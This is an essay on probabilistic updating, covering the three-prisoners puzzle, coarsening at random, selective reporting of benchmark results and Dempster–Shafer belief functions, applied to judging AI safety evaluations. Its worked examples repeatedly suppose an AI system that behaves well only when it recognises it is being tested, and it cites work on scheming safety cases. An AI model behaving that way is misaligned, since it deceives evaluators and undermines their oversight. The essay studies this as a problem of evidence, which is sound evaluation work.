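Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, uses an old puzzle to show how conditioning can go wrong. Art, Bob and Carl are in prison. One will die and the other two will go free, and Art gives each man a one-in-three chance of dying. The guard, who knows which man will die, may not tell Art his own fate but agrees to name another prisoner who will go free. He names Carl. If Art conditions on "Carl will go free", the probability of his own death rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob. So Art can apparently worsen his prospects just by asking, whatever the answer.

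The mistake is that Art conditioned on the fact that Carl will go free and left out how he came to hear it. Let q be the probability that the guard names Carl if Art is the one to die. If Bob is to die, the guard has to name Carl, and if Carl is to die, he can't. Then

P(Art dies | guard names Carl) = q/(1 + q).

If the guard chooses at random when he could name either Bob or Carl, Art's probability of dying stays at 1/3 after the answer "Bob". If the guard names Carl whenever he can, "Bob" means that Carl is the one to die, and Art is safe. The original answer of 1/2 is right only if the guard names Bob whenever he can.

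Shafer concludes that conditioning is strictly legitimate only if the probability model includes a protocol, a rule that fixes what a person could learn and under what conditions. In *Comment* (2021), he pictures a protocol as a branching tree. Three tests in a fixed order, each with a pass or a fail, have eight possible records. Any set of records is an event in the mathematical sense, so there are 256 events. But the tree has only seven branching points and eight end points, and a person following the tests as they happen is always at one of these. "The system passed at least one test" is an event with a probability, but it is not a point in the tree. A formula exists for conditioning on it, but the protocol has no moment when this is all someone has learned.

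### When a report can stand for the fact

Modelling every informant in detail would be tiresome and is often unnecessary. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern work out when a person can safely condition on the fact alone. They distinguish a naive space, which lists the ways the world might be, from a sophisticated space, which pairs each of these with what the person might hear. Art's naive space has three worlds, but his sophisticated space has four entries because the guard can give either of two answers if Art is to die. Conditioning in the sophisticated space is always correct if the probabilities there are right.

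The two spaces give the same answer under a condition called coarsening at random. Suppose a report leaves open a set U of worlds. The condition is that

P(report U | world w) is the same for every possible world w in U.

In words, the report must be equally likely in every world consistent with it. "Carl will go free" is consistent with the worlds where Art dies and where Bob dies. The guard is certain to give that answer if Bob is to die, so the condition holds only if he is also certain to give it when Art is to die, meaning q = 1.

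The condition holds for all probabilities only when the possible reports never overlap. A laboratory that always publishes its complete results meets it, since each set of results excludes every other. Grünwald and Halpern show that, if there are two possible reports and they overlap, the condition cannot hold for both unless the overlap is certain or impossible. It can hold for overlapping reports if somebody picks a measuring device independently of the state of the world and then reports whatever the device shows, as in Cox's coin example.

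The coarsening-at-random condition comes from the statistics of missing data. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a drug trial in which some patients drop out. If the drug worked differently for them, the patients who stayed give a misleading picture of its effect. Evaluations of AI agents also lose data when a run crashes or exceeds its time limit. Suppose that 80 of 100 scenarios finish and the system misbehaves in 4 of them, a rate of 5%. If misbehaviour makes a run longer, and half of the runs with misbehaviour fail to finish, then there were 8 cases in 100. The finished runs alone can't show whether this happened, because a mathematical result that Grünwald and Halpern cite shows that data of this kind never rule out coarsening at random. The evaluator would have to look at what the system was doing in the 20 unfinished runs.

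### Two suites and one announced pass

Now suppose that a developer runs two independent suites, A and B, each with the pass rates of the earlier example (0.9 for sound systems and 0.3 for unsound ones). If the system passes at least one, the developer announces that it passed a safety suite. A sound system passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and an unsound one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Given the announcement, the probability that the system is sound is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.51) = 0.66. A reader who thinks the developer ran only one suite will calculate 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

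With more suites, the announcement soon becomes nearly worthless.

| Suites run | Chance of an announcement if sound | Chance if unsound | Belief after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 5 | nearly 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

These figures assume that the results are independent for a given system. Real suites overlap, and if A and B always agreed, running both would be the same as running one, and the figure would still be 0.75. The right figure for two similar suites is probably somewhere in between. If a reader knows that the developer ran two independent suites and has announced nothing, that silence is also evidence, and her belief should fall to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.49), or 2%.

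The developer may also name the suite, and then the reporting rule matters even more. Suppose the developer prefers A and mentions B only if the system failed A. "It passed A" gives 0.75, just as if A had been the only test. "It passed B" gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.21) = 0.30, because the reader can infer that the system failed A. So a true report of a pass should make her think worse of the system than before. If the developer picks at random when there are two passes, either report gives 0.66. Coarsening at random explains these results. Under the preference for A, the developer is certain to report "it passed A" in every world where the system passed A, so the condition holds for that report. It fails for "it passed B", which the developer is certain to report if the system passed only B and never reports if the system passed both.

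The same arithmetic applies to attempts to break a system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 unsuccessful attempts to provoke harmful output, and compares a true rate of one in 1,000 with a rate of one in 2,000. The clean record favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while a single harmful output would have favoured the higher rate by 1.54 to 1. If the testers had made two such runs and reported only a clean one, the ratio favouring the lower rate would fall from 1.3 to 1.13.

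Repairs to a suite can also involve selection, even if everyone is honest. The faults in CORE-Bench came to light after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it, and people tend to look for faults when a score disappoints them. Suppose a system solves 70 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly fails 10 of those and wrongly passes 5 of the other 30, so the score is 65. A researcher who checks only the failures will correct the 10 and report 75. Each correction is right, but the score has gone from five points too low to five points too high. If she had checked a random sample of passes and failures, she would have found both kinds of error.

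### What developers choose to publish

Developers vary in which benchmarks they report. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most popular in about a quarter.

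Developers have many benchmarks to choose from, and readers can seldom compare results on the same ones. Developers also describe the same benchmark as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test, while others listed it under reasoning or agentic work.

None of this proves that anyone chose benchmarks by their results. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so models released earlier that year probably could not have used them all. The 139 models include image, audio and video generators, which need different tests from chatbots. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers may report more. Readers would need the number of unpublished results for the table above, but nobody outside the companies can count them.

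More direct evidence is scarce. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is one person's account of one family of models, but it describes a clear case of selection by outcome. Choosing models this way also means that the version a customer gets may not be the one that earned the score.

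*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for signs that developers train for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering results. It estimates the ability of many models twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading developer had published at least one result and once from all the others. Either practice should make models look better on the published set, but the comparison gave no statistically significant evidence of this. The result is reassuring, but the test is crude, because a benchmark counts as published for every model once a leading developer reports one score on it. If a developer left that benchmark out of its next announcement because of a bad score, the comparison would probably not detect the omission.

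Developers have less room to choose their tests when everyone uses the same one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the benchmarks in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three of those releases used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, as their only measure of bias or one of two. If a developer that usually reports BBQ leaves it out, readers have reason to ask why. The drawback is that readers then learn about bias from a single test, with whatever faults it has.

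Developers may also keep using a test after its faults are reported. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with the published literature. Baack and colleagues report that more than 60% of the mentions of the exam in that year's announcements came after this estimate. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so these errors affect at most about one question in twenty. This makes small differences between two models' scores less trustworthy, but it hardly justifies discarding the scores.

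### When nobody knows the reporting rule

Bayesians reply to the puzzle of the prisoners that Art should condition on everything he has learned, including the fact that the guard told him. For the evaluator, the evidence would be "the developer announced a pass on suite B", and she would need a probability for that announcement in each possible world. This procedure produces both the 0.66 and the 0.30 without any change to Bayes' rule.

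Shafer agrees that the theory requires this but objects that it often can't be done. To condition on having learned something, a person needs a model of her entire learning process, with a probability for everything she might have heard at every stage. In his view, Bayesians who leave this requirement unstated hide how demanding it is. Art may have no idea how the guard chooses between two names, which would leave him no basis for q. Sometimes nobody could have listed the possible messages beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a lost soldier whose headquarters radios that it doesn't know where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in a certain part of it. The soldier could hardly have assigned that message a probability in advance. An email from a provider about a bug in last year's grader is no easier to foresee, and a protocol has no branch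 for behaviour that nobody had listed.

Suppose the evaluator who reads the developer's announcement is sure that there were two suites, but has no idea which one the developer names when the system passes both. She can still work out that "It passed A" puts her belief that the system is sound somewhere from 0.30 to 0.75, depending only on that choice. (This assumes that the developer chooses in the same way for sound and unsound systems.) Reporting the whole range would be honest, but it may be too wide to help with a decision.

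van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, offer a way to get a single number. They treat the report as a move in a game against an opponent who wants to make prediction as hard as possible. Someone throws a fair die and says truthfully that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, where the only other thing he could have said is {3, 4, 5, 6}. Ordinary conditioning gives a 3 the probability 1/4. But if he tosses a coin whenever both reports are true, then in 6,000 throws he will say {1, 2, 3, 4} about 3,000 times, and the die will show a 3 in only 500 of those, or 1/6. For a listener who doesn't know his rule, the cautious answer under a standard measure of predictive accuracy is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. This limits her expected loss whatever rule he follows.

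As van Ommen and colleagues concede, few informants try to be as unhelpful as possible, and a company is more likely to want to make its performance look good. The greater difficulty for evaluators is that the method needs a complete list of the reports that could have been made. A reader of a product announcement doesn't know how many suites the developer ran or how many versions of the model it tried. The announcement may also leave out how the published tests were set up. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers varied considerably in what they disclosed about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Some gaps would be easy to fill, for example by stating the number of questions, but developers may have withheld other details, such as sample questions, because they could reveal dangerous information.

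Reviewers with much better access have also been wary of putting numbers on such evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Here the claim was that a Google DeepMind model was incapable of scheming, that is, secretly working towards goals of its own. The reviewers recommend asking how much more probable each test result is if the claim is true than if it is false. But they kept point estimates of these ratios out of their main text, because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and carried over to real use. In the main text they used words instead, saying, for instance, that the tests of stealth gave only weak support to the claim that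 the model lacked the stealth of a top human expert in deployment. This looks like a reasonable response to Shafer's problem, though ratings like "weak" are hard to combine across pieces of evidence.

In his earlier response, Shafer allows that a Bayesian argument from conditioning can still persuade without a protocol if there is no systematic bias in the choice of information. The evaluator's own 200 scenarios do well by that standard. She fixed the recipe beforehand, ran everything and kept every result, so she knows what she could have learned and when. The developer's announcement does much worse, because the people who chose what to announce had an interest in the answer. For evidence that arrives outside any protocol, Shafer recommends other tools, including the theory of belief functions that he and the statistician Arthur Dempster developed.

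## Learning an outcome and learning about the source: belief functions

An evaluator who gives a system a 50% chance of being sound may have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. The theory of belief functions distinguishes these cases, because support for a claim and support for its denial do not have to add up to 1. It also starts from separate pieces of evidence, each with a measure of how far the evaluator trusts its source, which is useful when she learns something new about an old test.

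### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose the evaluator thinks the system may be sound everywhere (S), sound only when it recognises a test (C), or unsound even in tests (U). Shafer calls such a list of mutually exclusive possibilities a frame.

The system passes her old suite. The scenarios contain cues that suggest a test, so a system of type C would pass as easily as one of type S. The pass is therefore evidence for the set {S, C}, but not for either member of it. She gives {S, C} a mass of 0.8 and leaves the other 0.2 on the whole frame, {S, C, U}. The 0.2 is the part of her belief that the pass leaves uncommitted, not evidence that the system is unsound.

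Shafer explains such numbers with the example of a witness. Betty tells him that a tree fell on his car, and in his experience 90% of witnesses like her are reliable. If she is reliable, the tree fell, but if she isn't, it may or may not have fallen. Her statement therefore gives him a 0.9 degree of belief that the tree fell and a 0 degree of belief that it didn't. Nobody had told him about a tree on his car before, so the 90% comes from witnesses who told him about other things. The evaluator could get her 0.8 in a similar way from the record of comparable test suites, even if those suites tested other systems for other faults.

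The computer scientist Judea Pearl is a critic of the theory, but Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives a compact statement of it. Belief in a claim A is the total mass on sets that imply A, and plausibility is one minus the belief in A's denial:

Bel(A) = Σ m(X), over all sets X contained in A,

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

After the old pass, belief in "S or C" is 0.8 and the plausibility of U is 0.2. Belief in S alone is 0, because {S} has no mass, but its plausibility is 1, because no evidence counts against it. The same is true of C.

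Dempster's rule combines two mass functions, m₁ and m₂, into one:

m(A) = Σ m₁(X) m₂(Y) / (1 − k).

The sum covers every pair of sets X and Y whose overlap is exactly A. Multiplying the masses assumes that the two sources are independent. k is the sum of the products for pairs with no overlap, such as {S, C} and {U}. The two sets in such a pair contradict each other, so the rule leaves these pairs out and scales up the rest.

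### Ruling out a possibility

Now suppose the evaluator learns that C is false, perhaps because engineers have shown that this system cannot tell her tests from ordinary use. She had 0.8 on {S, C}. Whether she can justifiably move that 0.8 to S depends on what she wants to know.

Smets (1993), in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions*, borrows a pair of examples from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. In the first, someone throws a die and a reliable witness says that the result is even, so the chance of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Dubois and Prade call this revision, because we have learned something new about the die. In the second, someone throws a hundred dice and we ask what proportion of the even ones are sixes. They call this focusing, because we have learned nothing new and are only applying what we knew to a narrower class. Bayes' rule gives 1/3 in both cases,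 which may be why probability theorists have paid little attention to the difference. With belief functions, revision and focusing can give different answers.

Smets then distinguishes two kinds of revision. He represents the evidence as a set of hypotheses, each with a probability and a set of propositions it proves. For the evaluator, the hypotheses are that the old suite was reliable (probability 0.8), which proves "S or C", and that it was unreliable (0.2), which proves nothing.

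In data-conditioning, she adds the new fact to what each hypothesis proves. If the suite was reliable, "S or C" and "not C" together prove S. If it was unreliable, she has only "not C". Her belief in S is therefore 0.8, and the plausibility of S is 1. Dempster's rule gives the same result when one of the two pieces of evidence is certain.

In source-conditioning, she keeps only the hypotheses that prove "not C" by themselves, and calculates how often those also prove S. This is the geometric rule, Bel(S and not C) / Bel(not C). Neither of her hypotheses proves "not C", so the fraction is 0/0 and the rule gives no answer.

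Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, treat a belief function as a set of lower bounds on probabilities. They condition every probability distribution that respects the bounds, then report the lowest and highest results. After the old pass, the only requirement is that S and C together have a probability of at least 80%. One such distribution gives C 80% and U 20%, so that no system outside C is sound. Another gives S 100%. The interval for S is therefore [0, 1]. The general formula for this lower-envelope rule is

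Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(B and not A)],

which here is 0/(0 + 0.2) = 0. Strictly, Fagin and Halpern define the rule only if Bel(B) is above zero, and the old pass gives "not C" no belief at all. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, deal with such cases by leaving out the distributions that make B impossible, which gives [0, 1] here.

| Rule | Interval for S after "not C" | What an evaluator can use it to find out |
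|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0.8 to 1 | How strongly the old pass supports soundness in this system, now that C is out of the question |
| Lower-envelope | 0 to 1 | What the old evidence implies about the proportion of sound systems among those not of type C |
| Geometric | Undefined | How much of the evidence that already excluded C also showed soundness |

Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, identify an assumption behind each rule. All three rules amount to conditioning a set of distributions. The lower-envelope rule keeps the whole set, Dempster's rule keeps only the distributions that make the new fact as probable as possible, and the geometric rule keeps only those that make it as improbable as possible. In the evaluator's case, Dempster's rule therefore treats C as if it had always had probability zero and the whole 0.8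 had been about S. The geometric rule makes C certain, so "not C" has probability zero and cannot be conditioned on.

They also describe a compromise, soft revision, which keeps every distribution that gives the new fact at least a chosen fraction of its maximum probability. If the evaluator chooses one half, "not C" must have had a probability of at least 50%. U can account for only 20 points of that, so S has at least 30. The probability of S given "not C" is therefore at least 30/50, and the interval is [0.6, 1]. To use this method, she has to judge how likely it was that the system could not recognise tests, but colleagues can at least challenge that judgement.

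### A new pass and a doubtful old one

So far the evaluator has learned about the system, but more often she learns about the tests. Suppose she builds a new suite without the cues, so that a system of type C should fail it, and the system passes. She puts 0.6 on {S} and leaves 0.4 on the whole frame, since the suite is new and she may have missed some cues. Dempster's rule combines the evidence from the two passes as follows.

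| | New pass: {S}, 0.6 | New pass: whole frame, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old pass: {S, C}, 0.8** | {S}, 0.48 | {S, C}, 0.32 |
| **Old pass: whole frame, 0.2** | {S}, 0.12 | whole frame, 0.08 |

Belief in S is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6. The plausibility of C is 0.4, and that of U is only 0.08.

She then finds that the old grader was careless and decides to trust the old pass half as much. She discounts it by multiplying its mass on {S, C} by 0.5 and moving the other half to the whole frame. Its mass is now 0.4 on {S, C} and 0.6 on the whole frame, and she combines it with the new pass again.

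| Weight of the old pass | Belief in S | Plausibility of C | Plausibility of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The old pass was evidence only against U. She loses that evidence, but her belief in S stays the same because the pass never favoured S over C.

Finding the cues would have the opposite effect. If she did not know about them at first, she would put the old pass's 0.8 on {S} alone, and the two passes together would give S a belief of 0.92. When she discovered the cues, she would move the 0.8 to {S, C}, which would lower the belief in S to 0.6 and leave the plausibility of U at 0.08. Unlike the careless grader, which weakens the old pass as evidence, the cues change which hypotheses it supports. She should not also discount the pass for the cues, because {S, C} already allows for them.

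Pearl's translation of masses into likelihoods can justify the discount of one half. He suggests that evidence supporting a claim to degree p corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p). The faulty grading script discussed earlier reduced the likelihood ratio for a pass from 3 to 1.5, which corresponds to halving the mass from 2/3 to 1/3.

If the system fails the new suite, the old pass matters even more. The failure is evidence against S, so she puts 0.6 on {C, U}. This is consistent with the old pass, because a system of type C would produce both results. Reducing the old pass from full weight to half weight lowers belief in C from 0.48 to 0.24 and raises the plausibility of U from 0.2 to 0.6. A careless grader in the old suite could therefore determine whether she suspects a system that recognises tests or one that is unsound.

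She can do these calculations only if she has recorded the two passes separately. Discounting the combined result by half would reduce belief in S to 0.3 and raise the plausibility of U to 0.54, even though she has found no fault in the new suite. The same applies within the old evidence. A mass of 0.8 on {S, C} could come from one suite, or from two independent suites with masses of 0.6 and 0.5, since 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the suite with 0.5 proves worthless, the mass should fall to 0.6, but she cannot work that out if she recorded only the 0.8. Evaluators therefore need to record the mass each source contributed and the reasons for it.

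With such a record, the order of combination does not matter. *A Precise Information Flow Measure from Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) points out that someone who uses Dempster's rule can set aside a possibly misleading piece of evidence and combine it later, when they know more about it. Under the lower-envelope rule, the order can matter. Fagin and Halpern acknowledge that conditioning on one fact and then on another can give a different result from conditioning on both at once, because the intermediate belief function loses information. An evaluator who uses their rule therefore has another reason to keep her original evidence.

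The new pass also makes the choice of rule matter less. If she now learns that C is false, with both passes at full weight, Dempster's rule gives S the interval [0.92, 1] and the lower-envelope rule gives [0.88, 1]. The geometric rule now works and gives exactly 1. The rules disagreed so widely before because she had no evidence that distinguished S from C.

### When one piece of evidence outranks another

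Dempster's rule treats the two pieces of evidence alike. *Bridging Jeffrey's Rule, AGM Revision and Dempster Conditioning* argues that this suits combination but not revision. If one source is less reliable than another, an evaluator can discount it and still combine the two symmetrically. In revision, by contrast, she accepts the new information as it stands and changes her old beliefs only as much as necessary. (AGM refers to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who developed a logical theory of such changes.)

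Suppose an outside reviewer studies the system's logs and puts 0.5 on {U} and 0.5 on {S, C}. If the reviewer worked independently of the two passes, the evaluator can combine the reviewer's judgement with them using Dempster's rule. The conflict k is 0.46, and rescaling the remaining mass gives a belief in U of only 0.07. But if the reviewer had already taken both passes into account, combining them with the reviewer's judgement would count them twice, and belief in U should be the reviewer's 0.5.

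Smets extends Jeffrey's rule to handle the second case. The extended rule keeps the reviewer's masses and uses the old evidence only to divide the 0.5 on {S, C}. Within that set, the two passes put 60% of the mass on {S} and 40% on {S, C}, so belief in S becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dempster's rule would have given 0.56. Both rules put mass on the same sets and differ only in the weights, as *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* notes about a similar rule.

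The division into 60% and 40% is an assumption. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* argues that a rule of this kind needs both new evidence and a judgement that the old assessments are still relevant. If the reviewer's logs also contained evidence about whether the system recognises tests, the evaluator could no longer use the old division between {S} and {S, C}.

Manes's (2026) University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Updating Uncertain Evidence*, covers the case where the new information is certain. It extends a model that stores pieces of evidence with separate degrees of certainty and derives beliefs from them only afterwards. Users can also set their own standard of justification, for instance by accepting only arguments that are consistent with all the others the evidence supports. To learn a fact, Manes reduces each piece of evidence to the part compatible with that fact, merges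 any pieces that have become identical, and recalculates the beliefs. With suitable settings, the result agrees with Dempster's rule. The algorithms run in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the amount of evidence.

The model is close to the record an evaluator needs, but it holds one degree of certainty for each set of possibilities, not one for each source. Two old suites that both support {S, C} would share an entry. After she learns "not C", the old and new passes both support {S}, so they would also merge, and she could not discount either one later. She would need to keep the original entries elsewhere and rerun the procedure whenever her trust in a source changes.

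### Belief in soundness and the probability of soundness

Pearl's main objection is that Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence proves A, while people usually need the probability that A is true. In his example, someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty. An evaluator deciding whether to approve a system has a similar need.

The belief given by Dempster's rule can be much higher than a Bayesian's probability. After the old pass and the news that C is false, Dempster's rule gives S a belief of 0.8. In Pearl's translation, the old pass favours S over U by 5 to 1. A Bayesian who started with equal odds would then give S a probability of 83%, but one who started out thinking unsound systems were five times as common as sound ones would reach only 50%. So 0.8 is not a safe lower limit on the probability of soundness.

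Discounting also has a different effect in a Bayesian analysis. If a Bayesian starts with equal probabilities for S, C and U, the two passes raise her probability of S to 68%. Discounting the old pass by half then lowers it to 61%, although belief in S stays at 0.6. Her probability falls because the old pass had raised it by making U less likely.

Shafer replies that belief functions are for cases where nobody can construct a convincing probability. In such cases, he argues, A has no true probability, so Bel(A) is not a lower bound on one. This defence is fair if the evaluator has no idea how common sound systems are. If she has a rough base rate, she should use it, and the theory allows her to. Pearl himself shows that combining a full set of prior probabilities with the evidence by Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

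Smets cites a related criticism by the philosopher Isaac Levi. A strict Bayesian assumes that a joint probability exists for the reliability of the source and the state of the world, even if we know only part of it. From that part we can calculate upper and lower conditional probabilities, and using Dempster's rule to get narrower bounds is unjustified. Smets agrees that the criticism succeeds if the joint probability exists, but denies that a probability must exist for every set of questions. In his version of the theory, mass is a portion of belief that can move to a more specific claim when new information justifies it. Shafer thinks this goes too far, because people still need examples such as the witness to calibrate their numbers. Without such an example, the evaluator would find it hard to explain why she chose 0.8 and not 0.6.

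Pearl also shows that beliefs can rise predictably. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Before Paul knows what the sandwich is, his belief that he will win is 0, because neither result of the toss would guarantee it. Whether he learns that it is ham or turkey, his belief rises to 1/2, because one result of the toss would now guarantee a win. He could therefore raise his belief just by asking. Dempster's rule leads to the same pattern in the three-prisoners puzzle. Pearl warns that people who base decisions on such beliefs will waste money on useless information.

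Shafer argues that the principle behind this objection is persuasive only when a protocol guarantees that we will learn one of two answers. He concedes that in that case, if either answer would raise a belief, it is odd for the belief not to be higher already. A planned test is such a protocol. An evaluator who knows that she will see either a pass or a fail, and can estimate the probability of each, has good reason to prefer ordinary probability. The case for belief functions is stronger when the evidence is an unexpected bug report or a developer's announcement that follows no known rule.

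### Suites that share faults

In Shafer's account, Dempster's rule also requires that the reliability of one source be independent of the reliability of the other, and that there be no systematic bias in how their messages interact. Two test suites that share scenarios, software or a grader will often not meet these conditions.

In the S, C, U example, suppose that the new suite is reliable only when the old one is. There is then a 60% chance that both are reliable, a 20% chance that only the old one is, and a 20% chance that neither is. Belief in S is still 0.6, but the plausibility of U is 0.2 rather than 0.08, so the new pass has added no evidence against U.

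In a more moderate case, the two suites share a grader that works properly with probability 0.9. If the grader works, the old scenarios are reliable with probability 8/9 and the new ones with probability 2/3, which gives the suites their overall figures of 0.8 and 0.6. The plausibility of U is then 0.13. To get this figure, the evaluator records the grader as a separate source. If she later loses confidence in it, she can lower the 0.9 and recalculate the support from both passes together.

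Repeated tests can raise the same problem. *A Precise Information Flow Measure from Imprecise Probabilities* notes that Dempster's rule does not suit repeated runs of a program in which someone uses each output to choose the next input. People who try to provoke harmful behaviour often choose each prompt based on the last response. The evaluator should treat such a session as one piece of evidence, rather than treating each response as independent evidence.

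### Learning that makes a belief less precise

The lower-envelope rule avoids the pattern in Pearl's sandwich example, but it can produce another odd result, dilation, in which the interval for a claim becomes wider whatever one learns. Gong and Meng illustrate dilation with two patients and two treatments, but two AI systems and two test suites work just as well. Suppose a fair coin decides which system takes suite A and which takes suite B. Nobody knows anything that favours either system, so the chance that the first will score higher is exactly 1/2. The evaluator then learns that the first system got suite A. If she has no idea which suite is easier, the chance could now be anything from 0 to 1. The same would be true if she had learned that it got suite B.

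The precise 1/2 came from the coin, which made up for her ignorance of the suites. Once she knows how it landed, that ignorance matters again, so her interval widens even though she has lost no knowledge. According to Gong and Meng, whether she should worry depends on how she uses the interval. Dilation is troubling if the interval is an estimate that should improve with more information, but if it sets the odds at which she would bet, a wider interval only means that she should decline more bets.

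Gong and Meng prove that the lower-envelope rule never leads to sure loss, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, while the geometric rule and Dempster's rule can. But if we start in complete ignorance about a claim, with an interval of [0, 1], conditioning by the lower-envelope or geometric rule leaves that interval unchanged however strong the evidence. Dempster's rule can narrow it, but sometimes does so too easily.

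Gong and Meng give the example of a boxer, a wrestler and a fair coin. We have no idea who will win the fight, and a witness tells us that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule then gives the boxer a 1/2 chance of having won, while the lower-envelope rule gives the interval [0, 1]. The wide interval seems right if the witness merely saw both events and noticed that they matched, but 1/2 is right if he knows that the coin somehow decides the fight. Gong and Meng conclude that each rule has a hidden protocol, so choosing between them requires judgement about how the information arose. An evaluator who hears that a system "does not recognise tests" should likewise ask whether somebody established how the system works or only failed to find a case of recognition.

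### When the system itself has changed

All these methods assume that the evaluator is learning more about a system that stays the same. Statisticians often call any such change of belief "updating", but Smets mentions that Dubois and Prade came to reserve the word for the case Katsuno and Mendelzon studied, in which the world itself changes and beliefs have to change to match it.

Suppose the developer retrains the system so that it can no longer recognise tests. The evaluator again learns "not C", but this time it is true only of the new version. The version that passed the old suite may well have been of type C, so she has to work out what each type would have become. If retraining leaves sound systems (S) sound and unsound systems (U) unsound, only type C changes. A type C system becomes S if it now behaves well all the time, or U if it now misbehaves in tests too.

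The old pass's 0.8 on {S, C} therefore moves to {S, U}, and the pass gives no support to S. When she learned "not C" about an unchanged system, Dempster's rule moved the same 0.8 to S. To move it to S here, she would need evidence that the retraining turns systems of type C into sound ones. Anthropic's experiments give her reason not to assume this, because training a model on near-copies of a test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in wider audits.

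With both passes at full weight, belief in S for the retrained system is still 0.6, which comes from the suite without cues, but the plausibility of U rises from 0.08 to 0.40. Discounting the old pass completely would have given the same figures for the wrong reason, because the old pass is still good evidence about the version tested.

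## When a new test reveals behaviour nobody had listed

Until now the evaluator has had a complete list of the ways a system might behave. Suppose instead that she starts with only two possibilities. The system is either sound or careless, where a careless system makes mistakes at about the same rate in tests and in ordinary use. After the system passes her old suite, she gives these possibilities 0.7 and 0.3. Then a colleague runs a new suite on another company's system and finds that it behaves well when something suggests a test and misbehaves otherwise. She had not considered that a system might do this. Nobody has retested her own system, but she now has reason to doubt the 0.7 she gave to its being sound.

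The mathematician Felix Hausdorff described this kind of learning in 1901, according to Shafer. Hausdorff wrote P_F(E) for the probability of E relative to F, a person's current knowledge. We may learn which of several recognised possibilities is true, or we may learn that there were more possibilities than we had realised, as people did when they found that the geometry of the world might not be Euclidean. In the second case, we move from P_F(E) to P_G(E), where G allows the wider set, but the notation gives no rule for making this move.

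Conditioning can't supply the rule, because a possibility missing from the list has no prior to multiply by a likelihood. Adding it with a prior of zero doesn't help, because it would stay at zero whatever the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two forms of what philosophers call awareness growth: expansion, in which a person adds a possibility outside all the old ones, and refinement, in which she splits an old possibility into finer ones.

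### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When new possibilities appear, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that for any two old possibilities A and B

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

If the evaluator gives the new type 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 7 to 3, so sound gets 0.56 and careless gets 0.24. The name fits because this rule adds possibilities and scales the others down, while conditioning removes possibilities and scales the others up. If she later rules out the new type, conditioning takes her back to 0.7 and 0.3.

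Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Suppose that, before the discovery, she was indifferent between a bet paying £3 if the system is sound and one paying £7 if it is careless, each worth £2.10 to her. After the discovery, suppose both bets pay nothing if the system is of the new type. Because both bets pay the same in the new case, it seems to give her no reason to prefer either. If she remains indifferent, the ratio of her probabilities for sound and careless must still be 7 to 3.

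The same reasoning applies to possibilities that a person had thought of but believed impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. An evaluator who had heard of systems recognising when they are being tested, but dismissed the idea, is in a similar position.

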